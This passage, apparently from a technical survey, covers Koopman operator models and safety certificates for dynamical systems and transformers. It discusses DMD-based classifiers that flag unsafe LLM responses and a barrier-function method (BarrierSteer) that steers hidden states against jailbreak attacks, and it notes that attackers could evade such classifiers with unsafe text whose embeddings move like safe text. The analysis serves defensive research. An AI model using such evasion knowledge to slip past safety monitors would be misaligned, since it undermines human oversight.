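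An engineer can sometimes separate the regular part from the rest. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko did this for a simulated fluid in a box with a moving lid, using the kinetic energy at 20,000 moments. Their method projects the signal onto a growing set of functions and averages over an increasingly long time, which suppresses the continuous part. The results depend on the Reynolds number, which rises with the fluid's speed:

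| Reynolds number | Long-run behaviour of the flow |
|---|---|
| up to about 10,000 | steady |
| about 10,000 to 15,000 | periodic |
| about 15,000 to 18,000 | several regular oscillations combined |
| above about 18,000 | a continuous part of a few per cent, which then grows |
| 22,000 and above | fully chaotic |

At 19,000, an engineer could keep the regular modes and treat the remainder as a disturbance. But a safety limit requires a bound on the disturbance that holds at every moment, and the few per cent is only an average share.

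Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko suggest that continuous spectra may help explain why language models lose accuracy over long outputs. This is an analogy, since they did not test any language models.

### Data from one region

Suppose an engineer records one trajectory of x' = x − x³ that starts at 0.5 and rises toward 1, so all the data lie between 0.5 and 1. From these data the engineer might find the coordinate y = 1/x² − 1, which obeys the linear equation y' = −2y, and the formula x = 1/√(1 + y), which recovers x exactly in that range. For a start at −0.5, the model then predicts that x approaches 1, while the true system goes to −1.

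No calculation on the recorded trajectory can reveal this error. Residuals on negative states would not reveal it either, because y obeys y' = −2y there too. The error is in the formula that recovers x, which the residual test does not check. To find it, an assessor has to obtain data from negative states and compare the recovered x with the real one.

One long trajectory is enough only if it keeps returning to every part of the region, and there is no general rate from which an engineer can calculate how long to wait. Independent random starts avoid the wait, but if each start has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing in a dangerous region, a sample of 1,000 starts has a 37% chance of missing it. An engineer who knows where the hazard lies should start the system there.

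Known symmetry can replace some of the missing data. Reversing the sign of x leaves the rule x' = x − x³ unchanged, so every positive trajectory has a negative mirror image. Pan and Duraisamy prove that when symmetries map one basin onto all the others, a linear model of that basin gives predictions for almost every state. The engineer has to know the symmetry from the system's equations or design, because data from one basin cannot establish it.

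### What no amount of data can settle

Better algorithms could remove only some of these failures. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko consider a hypothetical learner that can measure the next state from any number of starting states, to any accuracy. As it collects more data, it produces successive estimates of the spectrum (strictly, of the part that approximate eigenfunctions can reveal). These estimates should converge for every system in a given class.

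They prove that no algorithm achieves this for continuous, reversible maps of a disc that preserve area. The same is true for smooth, reversible maps of an interval, even when bounds on their derivatives are known. No randomised method can guarantee more than a 50% chance of convergence on every system in either class.

The proof for the disc constructs an adversary. After any finite amount of data, the learner has seen the rule F at only finitely many points. The adversary changes F between those points, so that the data remain correct but the spectrum changes drastically. A successful learner must eventually revise its estimate. The adversary then changes F again on a smaller scale, between the new points. If this continues forever, the changes converge to a single system in the class, on which the learner's estimates switch back and forth without end.

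Adding another limit helps. In a two-limit method, the engineer fixes a dictionary, adds data until the answer settles, then enlarges the dictionary and repeats. In general, there is no rule for how much data each dictionary needs, so the engineer never knows when to move on. The number of limits needed to compute the spectrum depends on what the engineer knows beforehand. In the table, a continuity bound is a formula that caps the distance between two next states, given the distance between the present ones.

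| What the engineer knows | Successive limits needed |
|---|---|
| A continuity bound, and that the system preserves volume | 1, with error bounds |
| Only a continuity bound | 2 |
| Only that the system is continuous and preserves volume | 2 |
| Only that the system is continuous | 3 |

The engineer can use the continuity bound to calculate how much data a dictionary needs. If the system preserves volume, an estimated eigenvalue with a small residual is close to the spectrum, which was not true for the two-by-two matrix above. Other knowledge about the operator can sometimes replace the assumption of volume preservation.

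Even with both, no algorithm can decide in a single limit whether a system has any eigenvalue other than 1. This affects anyone who trains an encoder to find exact linear coordinates. Approximate eigenfunctions are a more realistic goal, because under the same assumptions an algorithm can find them in a single limit and bound their error.

Using functions defined by a kernel makes some of these problems easier. In *Convergent Methods for Koopman Operators on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Boullé, Colbrook and Conradie (2025) show that this approach removes the large-data limit and the need to sample from a particular distribution. They prove that their algorithms use as few limits as possible, and that randomised algorithms with fewer limits cannot guarantee a success probability above two thirds.

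These theorems concern whole classes of systems that the learner knows only through data. An engineer who has a network's weights knows more and can often calculate a continuity bound from them, though it may be very loose. The network is less likely to preserve volume, because networks usually map many different states close together. A network on a digital computer also has finitely many states, so in principle an algorithm could compute its spectrum completely. But the 560 state variables of the compressed image classifier, at 16 bits each, have 2^8,960 possible values, which is too many for that calculation to be practical.

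### Checking a fitted model

An assessor should ask for data that the developer did not use to fit the Koopman model, including runs from the conditions nearest the hazard. The assessor should base the tolerance for the residuals on the safety argument. If the argument covers 1,000 steps and allows an average relative error of 0.05, the n × ε bound requires residuals below 0.00005. Even then, the error at individual states can exceed 0.05, because the bound limits only the average. The assessor should also keep the dictionary fixed and add data until the residuals settle, and only then enlarge the dictionary, because changing both at once can hide overfitting.

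If the developer says the model contains all the system's modes, the assessor should ask which assumptions support this claim. Without assumptions such as a continuity bound and volume preservation, a larger data set does not justify it.

A safety certificate may not need that claim, however. Proving that a set is invariant requires a bound on the one-step error at every state in a region, and a continuity bound also helps with this. Suppose one step at most doubles the distance between two states, and every state in the region lies within 0.01 of a sample. Using the sample's next state as the prediction then gives an error of at most 0.02. The assessor can check this bound without knowing any eigenvalues, although the number of samples needed again grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

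## Fitting Koopman models to transformers

Koopman methods are hard to apply to transformers because the update rule changes from layer to layer and attention links all the token positions. Several groups fitted Koopman models to transformers in 2026, mostly to understand or monitor the networks. Only one of these studies derives a truncation bound.

### Layers as time and attention as input

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, follow the residual stream at one token position through the layers. Each layer first runs attention and then a small feed-forward network called the MLP. If x is the residual stream and u is what attention adds to it, then

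next x = x + u + m(x + u)

where m is the MLP together with its normalisation step. Dhor and Chen treat u as an input from outside, like the inflow to the tank, so they don't have to track every position at once. They look for a list z of functions of x that obeys

next z = Az + Bu

Dhor and Chen ran GPT-2 small (12 layers), Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Qwen3-8B-Base (36 layers) on Wikipedia text and collected between 100,000 and a million samples per model. They fitted a separate A and B at each layer they analysed. The main dictionary has 32 functions. Some are the directions in which the residual stream varies most, and the others are random wave-shaped functions of the state. They compressed u to its 64 strongest directions because using all 4,096 on Qwen would have left only about 1.5 samples per unknown coefficient, and the fit would mostly have memorised the data.

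| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence exponent | −0.286 | −0.329 | −0.506 |
| Relative closure residual | 0.301 | 0.177 | 0.154 |
| Difference between neighbouring layers (× floor) | 3.2 | 12.0 | 6.1 |
| Shift when attention is treated differently (× floor) | 6.8 | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| Largest growing eigenvalue | 1.137 | 1.107 | 1.291 |

The floor is the difference between the eigenvalues of two fits at the same layer, each to a separate half of the data. Sampling alone can produce differences of about that size.

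### Do two samples give the same eigenvalues?

Nobody knows the true Koopman eigenvalues of a trained transformer, so Dhor and Chen measure how quickly the two halves come to agree. They prove that if the dictionary is closed and the sample is large enough, the error in the eigenvalues shrinks at least as fast as the sample size to the power −0.5, and that no method can guarantee a faster rate. The fit on Qwen reached that exponent. The exponent for GPT-2 was −0.286, so making the error ten times smaller takes about 3,100 times as much data, compared with 100 times at −0.5.

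The Qwen result is weaker than it looks. The exponent of −0.506 describes the worst-matched eigenvalue, while the median error shrank with an exponent of only −0.338. The theorem also applies only above a certain sample size, whose exact value depends on an unknown constant. Dhor and Chen roughly estimate that the Qwen sample was about a quarter of that size and the GPT-2 sample about 4%. Smaller dictionaries did better. On GPT-2, the exponent was −0.504 with 8 functions and −0.239 with 128.

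Agreement between the halves shows only that the estimation error is small. The fits to both halves use the same dictionary, so they have the same projection error and could agree perfectly on a wrong model.

The eigenvalues are also specific to one trained network. Dhor and Chen compared three copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, which differed only in their random starting weights. In all nine comparisons, the eigenvalues of two copies differed by at least 4.6 times the floor. Part of the difference may come from fitting a new dictionary to each copy. Either way, a developer who retrains a model can't assume the old fit still describes it.

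### The functions are only roughly closed

The relative closure residual is the size of the error in next z divided by the size of next z, over the whole sample. A closed dictionary would have a residual of zero if a fixed A and B also described the effect of the input. The main dictionary's residuals of 0.154 to 0.301 leave 2% to 9% of the energy in z unexplained. These are averages over Wikipedia text, and an individual state can have a much larger error.

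A low residual can also be meaningless, because constant functions always have one. The wave-shaped functions become nearly constant if they vary too slowly. Dhor and Chen point out this danger and chose not to tune the waves for each model. As a result, the fit was unstable in a late layer of Qwen.

Dhor and Chen also tried dictionaries from sparse autoencoders. These networks describe the residual stream with thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Interpretability researchers use these features because people can often name them. The 32 most frequently active features had residuals of 0.524 to 0.636, worse than random directions. But when Dhor and Chen picked the features whose activity varied most, the residual was typically 0.70 times the main dictionary's. An assessor who receives a residual for "the model's features" therefore needs to ask how the developer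 selected them.

Training can make features more nearly closed, much as a penalty on Hankel values made recurrent layers easier to truncate. Dhor and Chen trained new autoencoders on GPT-2 with a penalty on the closure error. The residual fell from 0.438 to 0.333, and the difference between the halves fell by 41%. But the variance the autoencoder failed to reconstruct rose from 22% to 26%, and the share of features in use fell from 77% to 58%. With a penalty ten times stronger, only 4% of the features remained in use.

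A better dictionary may never bring the fitting error to zero. By the theorem of Shang, Haseli and colleagues, a model of this form can be exact only if the input doesn't affect the nonlinear part of the system. Here the input is attention's output, which is added to the residual stream just before the MLP. If that output can change the stream in every direction, it affects the nonlinear part too, and under the theorem's conditions no dictionary can remove all the error. In practice attention mostly changes the stream in a few directions, so a good approximation may still be possible on ordinary text.

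### Layers differ, and attention is not really outside

The eigenvalues of neighbouring layers differ by 3 to 12 times the floor, so the change in the rule from layer to layer is too large to be sampling noise. When Dhor and Chen fitted one matrix to all the layers they analysed, the residual on new data rose from 0.263 to 0.433 on GPT-2, from 0.326 to 0.417 on Gemma and from 0.244 to 0.291 on Qwen.

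Treating attention as an outside input is also questionable, because the network computes u partly from x. Some combinations of the numbers in u are strongly correlated with z (0.82 to 0.96), although z explains only 8% to 22% of the variance of u overall. When Dhor and Chen removed the part of u that z predicts and repeated the fits, the eigenvalues moved by 5 to 9 times the floor. Dhor and Chen report both versions and leave open which one is right.

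Treating attention as an outside input can make an unstable system appear stable in a safety argument. Take the rule next x = 0.9x + u. If u comes from outside and stays bounded, x stays bounded too. But if u is 0.2x plus an outside part, the rule becomes next x = 1.1x plus that part, and x can grow without limit. An engineer can avoid this mistake by including attention in the state, which requires tracking all positions. Otherwise the proof has to cover every u within a range known in advance, as it did for the inflow to the tank. The weights provide such a range, because normalisation caps the size of what enters attention, but it may be far wider than the range attention produces in practice.

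### A truncation bound weighted by observed inputs

Weighting balanced truncation by the inputs seen in practice helps most when those inputs are concentrated in a few directions, as attention's outputs are. On Qwen, the effective rank of these outputs (total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction) is 10.8, compared with 4,096 if all directions had equal variance. Dhor and Chen use this concentration to derive a smaller bound.

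Suppose two inputs each drive their own state variable, and both variables have a Hankel value of 1. Dropping the second variable gives a standard error bound of 2. Now suppose the first input typically has size 1 and the second only 0.1. If the engineer measures each input in units of its typical size, the second Hankel value falls to 0.1 and the bound to 0.2. For inputs that vary together, Dhor and Chen replace B with B × G^(1/2), where G is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The usual theorem then applies to the rescaled system:

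energy gain of the error, from rescaled inputs ≤ 2 × sum of the dropped weighted Hankel values

They estimate that when there are many input directions, the weighting multiplies the bound by about √(effective rank / number of directions). For Qwen this is √(10.8/4,096), or about 0.05. But the fitted model uses only 64 directions, so the formula suggests a factor of √(10.8/64), or about 0.41.

The smaller bound applies to ordinary text. A prompt that produces unusual attention outputs could raise the second input in the example to size 1, ten times its usual size, and the error could then be as large as 2 again. Like the standard bound, the weighted bound limits the energy of the error but not its peak.

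The theorem assumes that the linear model is exact, but the fits have nonzero residuals. It also assumes that the model is stable. When Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of the residual stream's length to the dictionary, every fit had an eigenvalue above 1, close to the factor by which the length grows per layer. On Qwen, the eigenvalue was 1.291 and the measured growth factor was 1.33. A model with an eigenvalue above 1 generally has no Gramians. Leaving the length out of the dictionary may hide the growth, but the stream still grows.

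Dhor and Chen suggest multiplying A by a number small enough to bring every eigenvalue below 1, then correcting the bound. On Qwen, that number has to be below 0.775. Undoing the scaling over the 18 layers from the middle of the network to the end can multiply an error by about 100.

Another difficulty is that the theorem describes one rule that repeats forever. A bound computed from the fit at layer 18 would apply to a network that runs layer 18 again and again, but the real network runs it only once. Truncation bounds for a fixed period would suit a transformer better, but they would have to allow for matrices that change at every step.

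Even if all the assumptions held, the bound would cover only the reduction from the 32 functions to fewer. The much larger reduction, from the 4,096 numbers of Qwen's residual stream to 32 functions, has no bound, only an average residual. That residual measures errors in the 32 functions, not what they leave out. In a separate fit on GPT-2 with 128 functions, reconstructing the residual stream from the functions had a median error of 23%. A linear model with 32 state variables is also already small enough for most linear methods, so an engineer would gain little from reducing it further.

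Dhor and Chen do not report Hankel values or the value of the bound for any of the three models, so the size of the bound in practice is unknown. They present the eigenvalues as a fingerprint of a model and say that this fingerprint does not certify robustness or make the model readable.

### One linear map for 36 layers

A single matrix can predict a transformer's state at each layer surprisingly well from its state at the layer before. Kayal and Dashti (2026) tested this in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* on Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. They took 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. For each subject, they fitted one matrix of rank 100 to all the layers together, with no separate input for attention. Starting from the true state at each layer, the matrix predicted the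 next state with an average error of 18.4% of that next state's length.

Much of this accuracy comes from the network's design rather than from what the matrix has learned. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the next state resembles the present one. On five of the subjects, predicting no change gave an error of 24.5%, and the fitted matrix reduced this by about a fifth, to 19.0%.

The quality of the fit varies with depth:

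| Transition | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| into layer 1 | none |
| layer 1 to 2 | 35% |
| layer 2 to 3 | 48% |
| middle layers | about 99% |
| into the last layer | 73% |

Explaining 99% of the variance still leaves an error of about 10% of the state's length, because variance is computed from squared errors. It also doesn't show that the matrix captures what a layer does. If a layer changes the state by only 10% of its length, predicting no change also explains 99% of the variance. In six other models, from the Qwen and Llama families, the fit was also poor at both ends of the network and close in the middle.

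A more demanding measure divides the error by the size of the change the layer makes. In Kayal and Dashti's figures, this ratio is roughly 19.0/24.5, or 0.78. Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, calculated a similar ratio for LLaMA-2-7B, fitting a separate matrix to each layer. It rose from 0.45 in the early layers to 0.72 in the late ones. They warn that the ratio can be high simply because a layer changes little. Still, both studies suggest that a linear map misses around half or more of the change a typical layer makes, and that the fit is close mainly because much of the layer's input passes through unchanged.

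Kayal and Dashti also tried kernel methods. The best kernel model had an error of 64%, far worse than predicting no change. This doesn't rule out other functions, since they tested only one type of kernel.

Kayal and Dashti mainly compared subjects, using the space spanned by the 50 strongest modes of each subject's fitted matrix. When they split a subject's questions into two halves and fitted each half separately, the closest match among all 57 subjects was the same subject 97% of the time. The fitted directions therefore depend reliably on the topic. This helps researchers study a model, but it makes certification harder because a reduced state fitted to biology questions may leave out directions that matter for law. Kayal and Dashti note that a simpler summary, such as each subject's average state, might separate the topics as well.

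All these errors also start from the true state at each layer, whereas a reduced model that runs on its own accumulates them.

### Training failures, edited classifiers and game-playing agents

Kim and colleagues fitted their matrices mainly to predict whether a training run would fail. Before training starts, they compute the eigenvalues of each layer, discard those with a residual above 0.1, and count the share whose size is between 0.90 and 1.05. They argue that a high share means the layers barely damp disturbances, which makes training at high learning rates risky. The share predicted failure with a score of 0.995, where 1 means every failing run ranks above every successful one and 0.5 is chance.

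This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that only checks for normalisation layers would score about 0.989 on the runs in the main comparison. Of the 84 runs without these layers, 81 failed, and none of the 130 runs with them did.

The experiments on preventing failure are more informative because they change the eigenvalues directly. In a difficult setting without normalisation, a training penalty that steers eigenvalues away from the risky range reduced failures from 16 of 24 runs to 3. It added about 11% more computation. Clipping large gradients, a common remedy, still left at least 12 failures. In a 350-million-parameter model, the penalty reduced failures from 6 of 24 to 3. The method makes training more reliable but does not guarantee anything about how the trained model behaves.

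The workshop paper *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics* uses a learned encoder to find functions of a network's internal state that evolve linearly from layer to layer. Because the resulting model is linear, it is easy to edit, and the researchers used it to make classifiers forget a chosen class in two small tasks, one of them recognising handwritten digits. The edit is made to a model of the network, and the paper's abstract gives no bound on what else it changes.

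A Koopman model can also treat steps in an environment as time. Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, recorded agents trained by trial and error on three simple control tasks and fitted a linear model with the agent's actions as inputs. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, one training method barely increased the reward over the first 1,000 rounds. In the later part of that period, the fitted model's largest eigenvalue was already moving towards greater stability. The reward then began to rise and had improved greatly by round 1,600. A developer could use this signal to decide whether to continue training.

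However, a stable fit does not mean that the agent is good or safe. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing a two-part arm above a line, better agents had less stable fits because the task rewards a brief, violent motion. The fits also have the same problem as attention in transformers, since the agent chooses each action after seeing the state. Redman offers these measures as a way to interpret and compare agents.

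### Classifying unsafe responses

In *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), Wilson and Akrout introduced a way to use Koopman models to classify a language model's responses as correct or made-up. They convert each token of a response into a vector with a separate embedding model, then fit one linear model to correct responses and another to made-up ones. A new response gets the label of whichever linear model better predicts its sequence of vectors.

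*Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) applies this to safety and adds a pair of models for prompts. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe responses caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On BeaverTails, a set of human-written prompts with labelled responses, the best score was 86.7%, for responses of at least 150 tokens, and the method missed about one unsafe response in ten. A moderation model trained for the task had reached 87.3%. On Aegis, another set of labelled conversations, the method's best score was 77.0%, and it missed about one unsafe response in five.

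This is the only approach in the group with a proved error rate. Two systems can visit the same states in the same proportions and still move differently, like points that circle in opposite directions. A classifier that ignores the order of the tokens can't tell such systems apart, but one that predicts the next token's vector can. Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, prove that the second classifier's chance of a wrong label falls exponentially with the length of the response. Reducing that chance from 1% to one in a million would take about three times as many tokens.

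The proof assumes that each response comes from one of two stable linear systems with independent, bell-shaped noise. In tests on made-up answers, the noise was roughly bell-shaped and the separation between the two classes grew with length, as predicted. The safety results fit the theory less well. On Aegis, with the embedding model that scored best, accuracy was 80.3% over responses of any length and 80.2% over those of at least 150 tokens. If errors fell exponentially with length at a useful rate, accuracy should have been much higher on the longer responses. One likely reason is that unsafe text is too varied for a single linear system to describe. The theorem also does not address attackers who try to evade the classifier by finding unsafe text whose vectors move like those of safe text.

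Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the label on a finished piece of text. The vectors come from the embedding model, not the language model's own state, so the theorem does not limit what the language model will produce next. The guarantee could support a filter that blocks some unsafe responses, but developers would still have to measure the filter's error rate on realistic data.

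## Carrying a safety certificate from the reduced model to the full system

A proof about a reduced model covers the full system only if it allows for the difference between them. If the full system's output never differs from the reduced model's by more than some error bound, and the reduced model's output always stays at least that far inside the safety limit, then the full system's output stays inside the limit too. This argument works for any reduction method, provided the error bound holds at every moment and for every permitted input.

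### A margin at least as large as the error

In the two-tank example from the discussion of balanced truncation, suppose the inflows have size at most 1. The reduced model's output never exceeds 1.035, and the error never exceeds its peak gain of 0.183, so the true total never exceeds 1.035 + 0.183 = 1.218. This certifies a limit of 1.25 but not one of 1.20, even though the true total never exceeds 1.10. The bound is loose because it adds two worst cases that cannot happen together. The reduced output approaches 1.035 only after a long steady inflow, whereas the error reaches 0.183 only if the inflow reversed recently.

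The same numbers can show that a limit is unsafe. A steady inflow brings the reduced output close to 1.035, so the true total reaches at least about 0.85 and would exceed a limit of 0.80. For limits between about 0.85 and 1.22, this reduced model can't show whether the limit is safe or unsafe.

A different reduced model, which keeps the level of the slow tank and ignores the fast one, can certify the limit of 1.20. Its output never exceeds 1.00 and its error never exceeds 0.10, so the full system's output can't exceed 1.10, which is exactly the true peak. This model has the larger energy error of the two, but it supports the stronger certificate.

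All these figures assume that both tanks start at their normal levels. *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) gives this assumption as a reason why model reduction alone does not produce a sound abstraction. The paper bounds the error caused by the starting state and the error caused by the inputs separately, then adds the bounds. If the fast tank can start anywhere between 0 and 1, the starting-state error is up to 0.78 for the balanced model. The engineer can then certify only limits above about 2.0, even though the true total still never exceeds 1.10.

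They also bound the error of each output separately. If a temperature can be wrong by 0.1 and a pressure by 5, a single margin for both would have to be 5, which might rule out every useful temperature limit.

### Approximate simulation and bisimulation

Computer scientists have a general definition of when one system can stand in for another. It uses a relation that pairs states of the full system with states of the reduced one. For systems without inputs, the relation is an ε-approximate simulation if it meets three conditions:

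1. Every starting state of the full system has a partner among the starting states of the reduced system.
2. If two states are partners, their next states are partners too.
3. Partners are never more than ε apart.

For an ε-approximate bisimulation, every starting state of the reduced system must also have a partner in the full one. If the system has inputs, the second condition must hold for every permitted input. The distance in the third condition can be between whole states or only between the outputs that define the hazard.

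To prove the full system safe, one enlarges the unsafe set by ε, adding every point within ε of it. If the reduced system never enters the enlarged set, the full system never enters the original one, because any unsafe full state would have a matching reduced state at most ε away, inside the enlarged set. For the tanks with a limit of 1.25, the enlarged unsafe set starts at 1.25 − 0.183 = 1.067, and the reduced output never gets above 1.035.

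A simulation relation is enough to prove safety. The extra condition for bisimulation matters when the reduced system fails, because it lets the engineer conclude that the full system can come within ε of the same failure. Without that condition, the failure might start from a reduced state that corresponds to no state of the full system.

*Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) studies when an approximate bisimulation exists between a continuous system and one with a short list of discrete states. A known sufficient condition is that trajectories from different starting states converge. The rule next x = 2x makes them diverge. Two states 0.001 apart are about 1 apart after ten steps, and if x can grow without limit, no fixed error bound ε works.

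If x stays between 1 and 16, an abstraction does exist, and the smallest has 16 states with ε = 1 and 32 with ε = 0.5. But the engineer may need high precision only in one part of the range. When Coppola and colleagues let the permitted error rise from 0.5 at x = 1 to 3 at x = 13, eight states were enough. If the permitted error is proportional to x, an abstraction exists even on the unlimited range. Varying the permitted error is useful if the hazard lies where that error is small.

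Networks that have to remember things may not meet the convergence condition, for the same reason that a one-bit circuit fails Kawano's conditions for balancing.

### An error budget

The margin has to cover every difference between the reduced model and the real system. For a Koopman model that an engineer fits to data and then truncates, there are at least five things to account for:

| Item | How it enters | What engineers can usually establish |
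|---|---|---|
| Fitting (estimation error) | at every step | a bound with high probability, mostly on the average over states |
| Closure (projection error) | at every step | a bound at every state, if the dynamics are smooth and the samples dense |
| Truncation | once for the whole run | a bound on the peak, if the linear model is stable and fixed |
| Read-out, the formula from the reduced state to the hazard | at each moment, without building up | an error rate on labelled examples, if the formula is learned |
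| Growth over time | multiplies earlier errors | a worst-case factor per step, often a loose one |

Suppose each step adds an error of at most 0.01 from fitting and 0.02 from closure, and shrinks inherited errors to nine tenths of their size. The accumulated error from these two sources then never exceeds 0.03 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.30. With another 0.18 for truncation and 0.05 for read-out, the reduced output has to stay at least 0.53 inside the limit. If inherited errors instead persist at full size, the fitting and closure errors can reach 0.90 after 30 steps. If inherited errors grow by a tenth per step, the total from fitting and closure can reach 4.9 over the same period, which is much larger than the truncation and read-out errors.

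So a model that looks accurate after one step can be useless after many. Take a one-step error of 5% of the state's length, and suppose that errors merely add up while this length stays the same. Over 30 layers they can reach

30 × 5% = 150%

which is more than the state itself. Contraction prevents this. If each step multiplies inherited errors by a factor c below 1, the total never exceeds the one-step error divided by 1 − c. For a one-step error of 5%, that is 50% when c is 0.9 and 20% when c is 0.75.

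A transformer's design doesn't guarantee contraction, because the residual stream carries errors forward. The single linear map that Kayal and Dashti fitted to Qwen2.5-3B had an average one-step error of 18.4%, and errors of that size would exceed 100% after six layers if they added up. They may partly cancel in practice, but a certificate would need proof that they do.

### Systems where the transfer works

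The transfer is most mature for linear systems. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues reduced systems with about a thousand state variables to tens of variables. The error from the reduction was small enough for SpaceEx, an existing reachability tool, to prove or disprove their chosen safety properties. Their method also covers a class of systems that switch periodically between linear rules. An earlier approach bounded the starting-state error by simulating both models from every corner of the set of starting states. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, so that approach works only for small systems or simple starting sets.

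In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025), Lutkus, Wang and colleagues work out the conditions a learned reduced state of a nonlinear system must satisfy for a stability or safety guarantee to carry over to the full system. An encoder compresses the full state x into a reduced state z. The engineer designs a controller for a model of z, proves that the model is stable or safe under this controller, and then runs the controller on the real system through the encoder.

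There are two ways to get from the present full state to the next reduced state. Either the real system takes a step and the encoder compresses the result, or the encoder compresses the present state and the reduced model takes the step. The conjugacy error γ is the largest difference between the two results over all states in a region. In continuous time, the same comparison uses rates of change.

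Suppose the engineer has found a function V that measures distance from the target and shrinks at rate ρ in the reduced model. Let L be the most that V can change per unit change in z. In the real system, the rate of change of V is at most

Lγ − ρV

V therefore keeps falling while it is above Lγ/ρ, but the proof does not show that it falls below that level. With L = 2, γ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, the level is 0.04. Modelling error had a similar effect in the draining tank, where an error of e raised the smallest workable cap by 10e.

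For safety, every full state that the encoder maps into the reduced safe set must be safe. The balanced model of the two tanks doesn't meet this condition. Its reduced state z is about 0.98·x1 + 0.19·x2. This is zero when both tanks are at their normal levels, but it is also roughly zero when x1 = −1.9 and x2 = 10, where the total is about 8. No range of z by itself excludes a high total. The earlier margin argument avoided this problem because a limited inflow and a start from rest keep x2 between −0.1 and 0.1.

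Lutkus and colleagues demonstrate the theory by stabilising a pole on a moving cart, which has four state variables, and by keeping two vehicles from colliding. Bounding γ is harder for larger systems because it is a worst case over the full state space. Reduction makes the certificate easier to find, but somebody still has to bound γ over that full space. Training an encoder to make the conjugacy error small on samples does not provide that bound.

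Koopman controllers handle model error through robust control, which means designing a single controller that works for every system the error bound allows. Suppose the fitted model is next z = 1.1z + u, and the true next value can differ from this by up to 0.2 × |z|. With u = −0.6z, the next |z| is at most (0.5 + 0.2) × |z| = 0.7 × |z|, so the true system settles at zero even though the engineer knows its rule only approximately. *An overview of Koopman-based control* (Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that extend this reasoning to nonlinear systems, using either a fixed feedback rule or a controller that replans at each step. The designs with guarantees combine the fitted model with a bound on its error. The survey turns to bilinear models, in which inputs multiply the state, because researchers can derive error bounds for these models from finite data. The guarantee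 then covers the underlying system and not just the fitted model. If the error bound holds with 99% probability, so does the guarantee.

### Reachability in a latent space

A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but this hazard is hard to write as a formula in joint angles. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) lets a robot learn the hazard from images. It trains a world model that turns camera images into a latent state and predicts how actions change that state. A classifier ℓ gives each latent state a score, which is negative if the image shows a failure.

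The next task is to find the states from which failure is no longer avoidable. Reachability analysis assigns each state the lower of two numbers, its present score and the best value that the robot can still secure from there:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of the expected V(next z) }

If V is negative, the filter takes over from the robot's usual controller and chooses the action with the highest value.

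In simulation, the latent state had 544 numbers, far fewer than the 49,152 in a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. But the true state of the simulated car in one of the tests has only three, two coordinates and a heading. A grid over 544 dimensions is infeasible, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning on runs that the world model generates. In the car test, they stop each run after 25 steps to keep it from drifting too far from the training data. They also discount the future, which makes the learning problem well behaved but changes V slightly.

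In experiments, the filter's warnings reached an F1 score of 0.984, and the filter reduced the failures of a controller trained by imitation by 63.6%. On a real robot arm, it let people move an open bag of sweets freely but corrected motions that would have caused a spill.

This is not yet a certificate. Nakamura and colleagues point out that even an exact solution would offer assurance only relative to the data behind the world model and the classifier. The error budget would need worst-case error bounds for the world model, the classifier and the approximation of V, but the experiments report only measured performance. The formula also averages over the world model's random predictions, which can hide a risk of failure. If an action leads to a value of 1 with 90% probability and −1 with 10%, its expected value is 0.8 despite the 10% chance of failure. Nakamura and colleagues note that a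 more cautious measure could replace the average.

### Barrier functions on a language model's hidden states

With language models, researchers have tried to skip the search for a reduced model and put a barrier function directly on the hidden state. BarrierSteer, which Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Barrier Steering*, works in three stages:

1. Run the language model on conversations with safe and unsafe responses, and record a hidden state at every token of each response.
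2. Train one or more small networks as barriers. All of them should be at least 0 on states from safe responses, and at least one should be negative on states from unsafe responses.
3. While the model writes, evaluate the barriers at each token. If one is negative, change the hidden state as little as the barrier condition allows, then continue.

If there are many barriers, BarrierSteer combines them into one using a smooth approximation to their minimum. The correction then has an explicit formula, so the method does not have to search for it. In tests on four model families and ten kinds of attack, BarrierSteer substantially reduced the attacks' success while preserving performance on general knowledge and mathematics. Its steering step was 58 to 79 times faster than that of SaP, an earlier method that searches for an acceptable state by gradient descent.

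The guarantee is narrower than the word "barrier" may suggest. In the proof for a car, the dynamics limit what the controller can do, because brakes need time to work. BarrierSteer models the hidden state locally as

rate of change of h = u

where u is the correction. The controller can thus move the state in any direction, and keeping it on one side of a boundary is easy. The formula contains nothing about how a transformer computes its next hidden state, so the filter has to check again at every token. It also uses a straight-line estimate of the barrier, which can be wrong if the boundary curves sharply.

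The link between the barrier and the hazard still has to be established. Tran, Verma and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property. This is difficult because the training labels apply to whole responses. If a response has 200 tokens and only the last 50 contain dangerous instructions, all 200 hidden states count as unsafe examples, including those from a polite opening sentence. The barriers were useful against the attacks tested in the study, but the tests do not bound the error of the read-out.

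### Why almost any function can be a barrier

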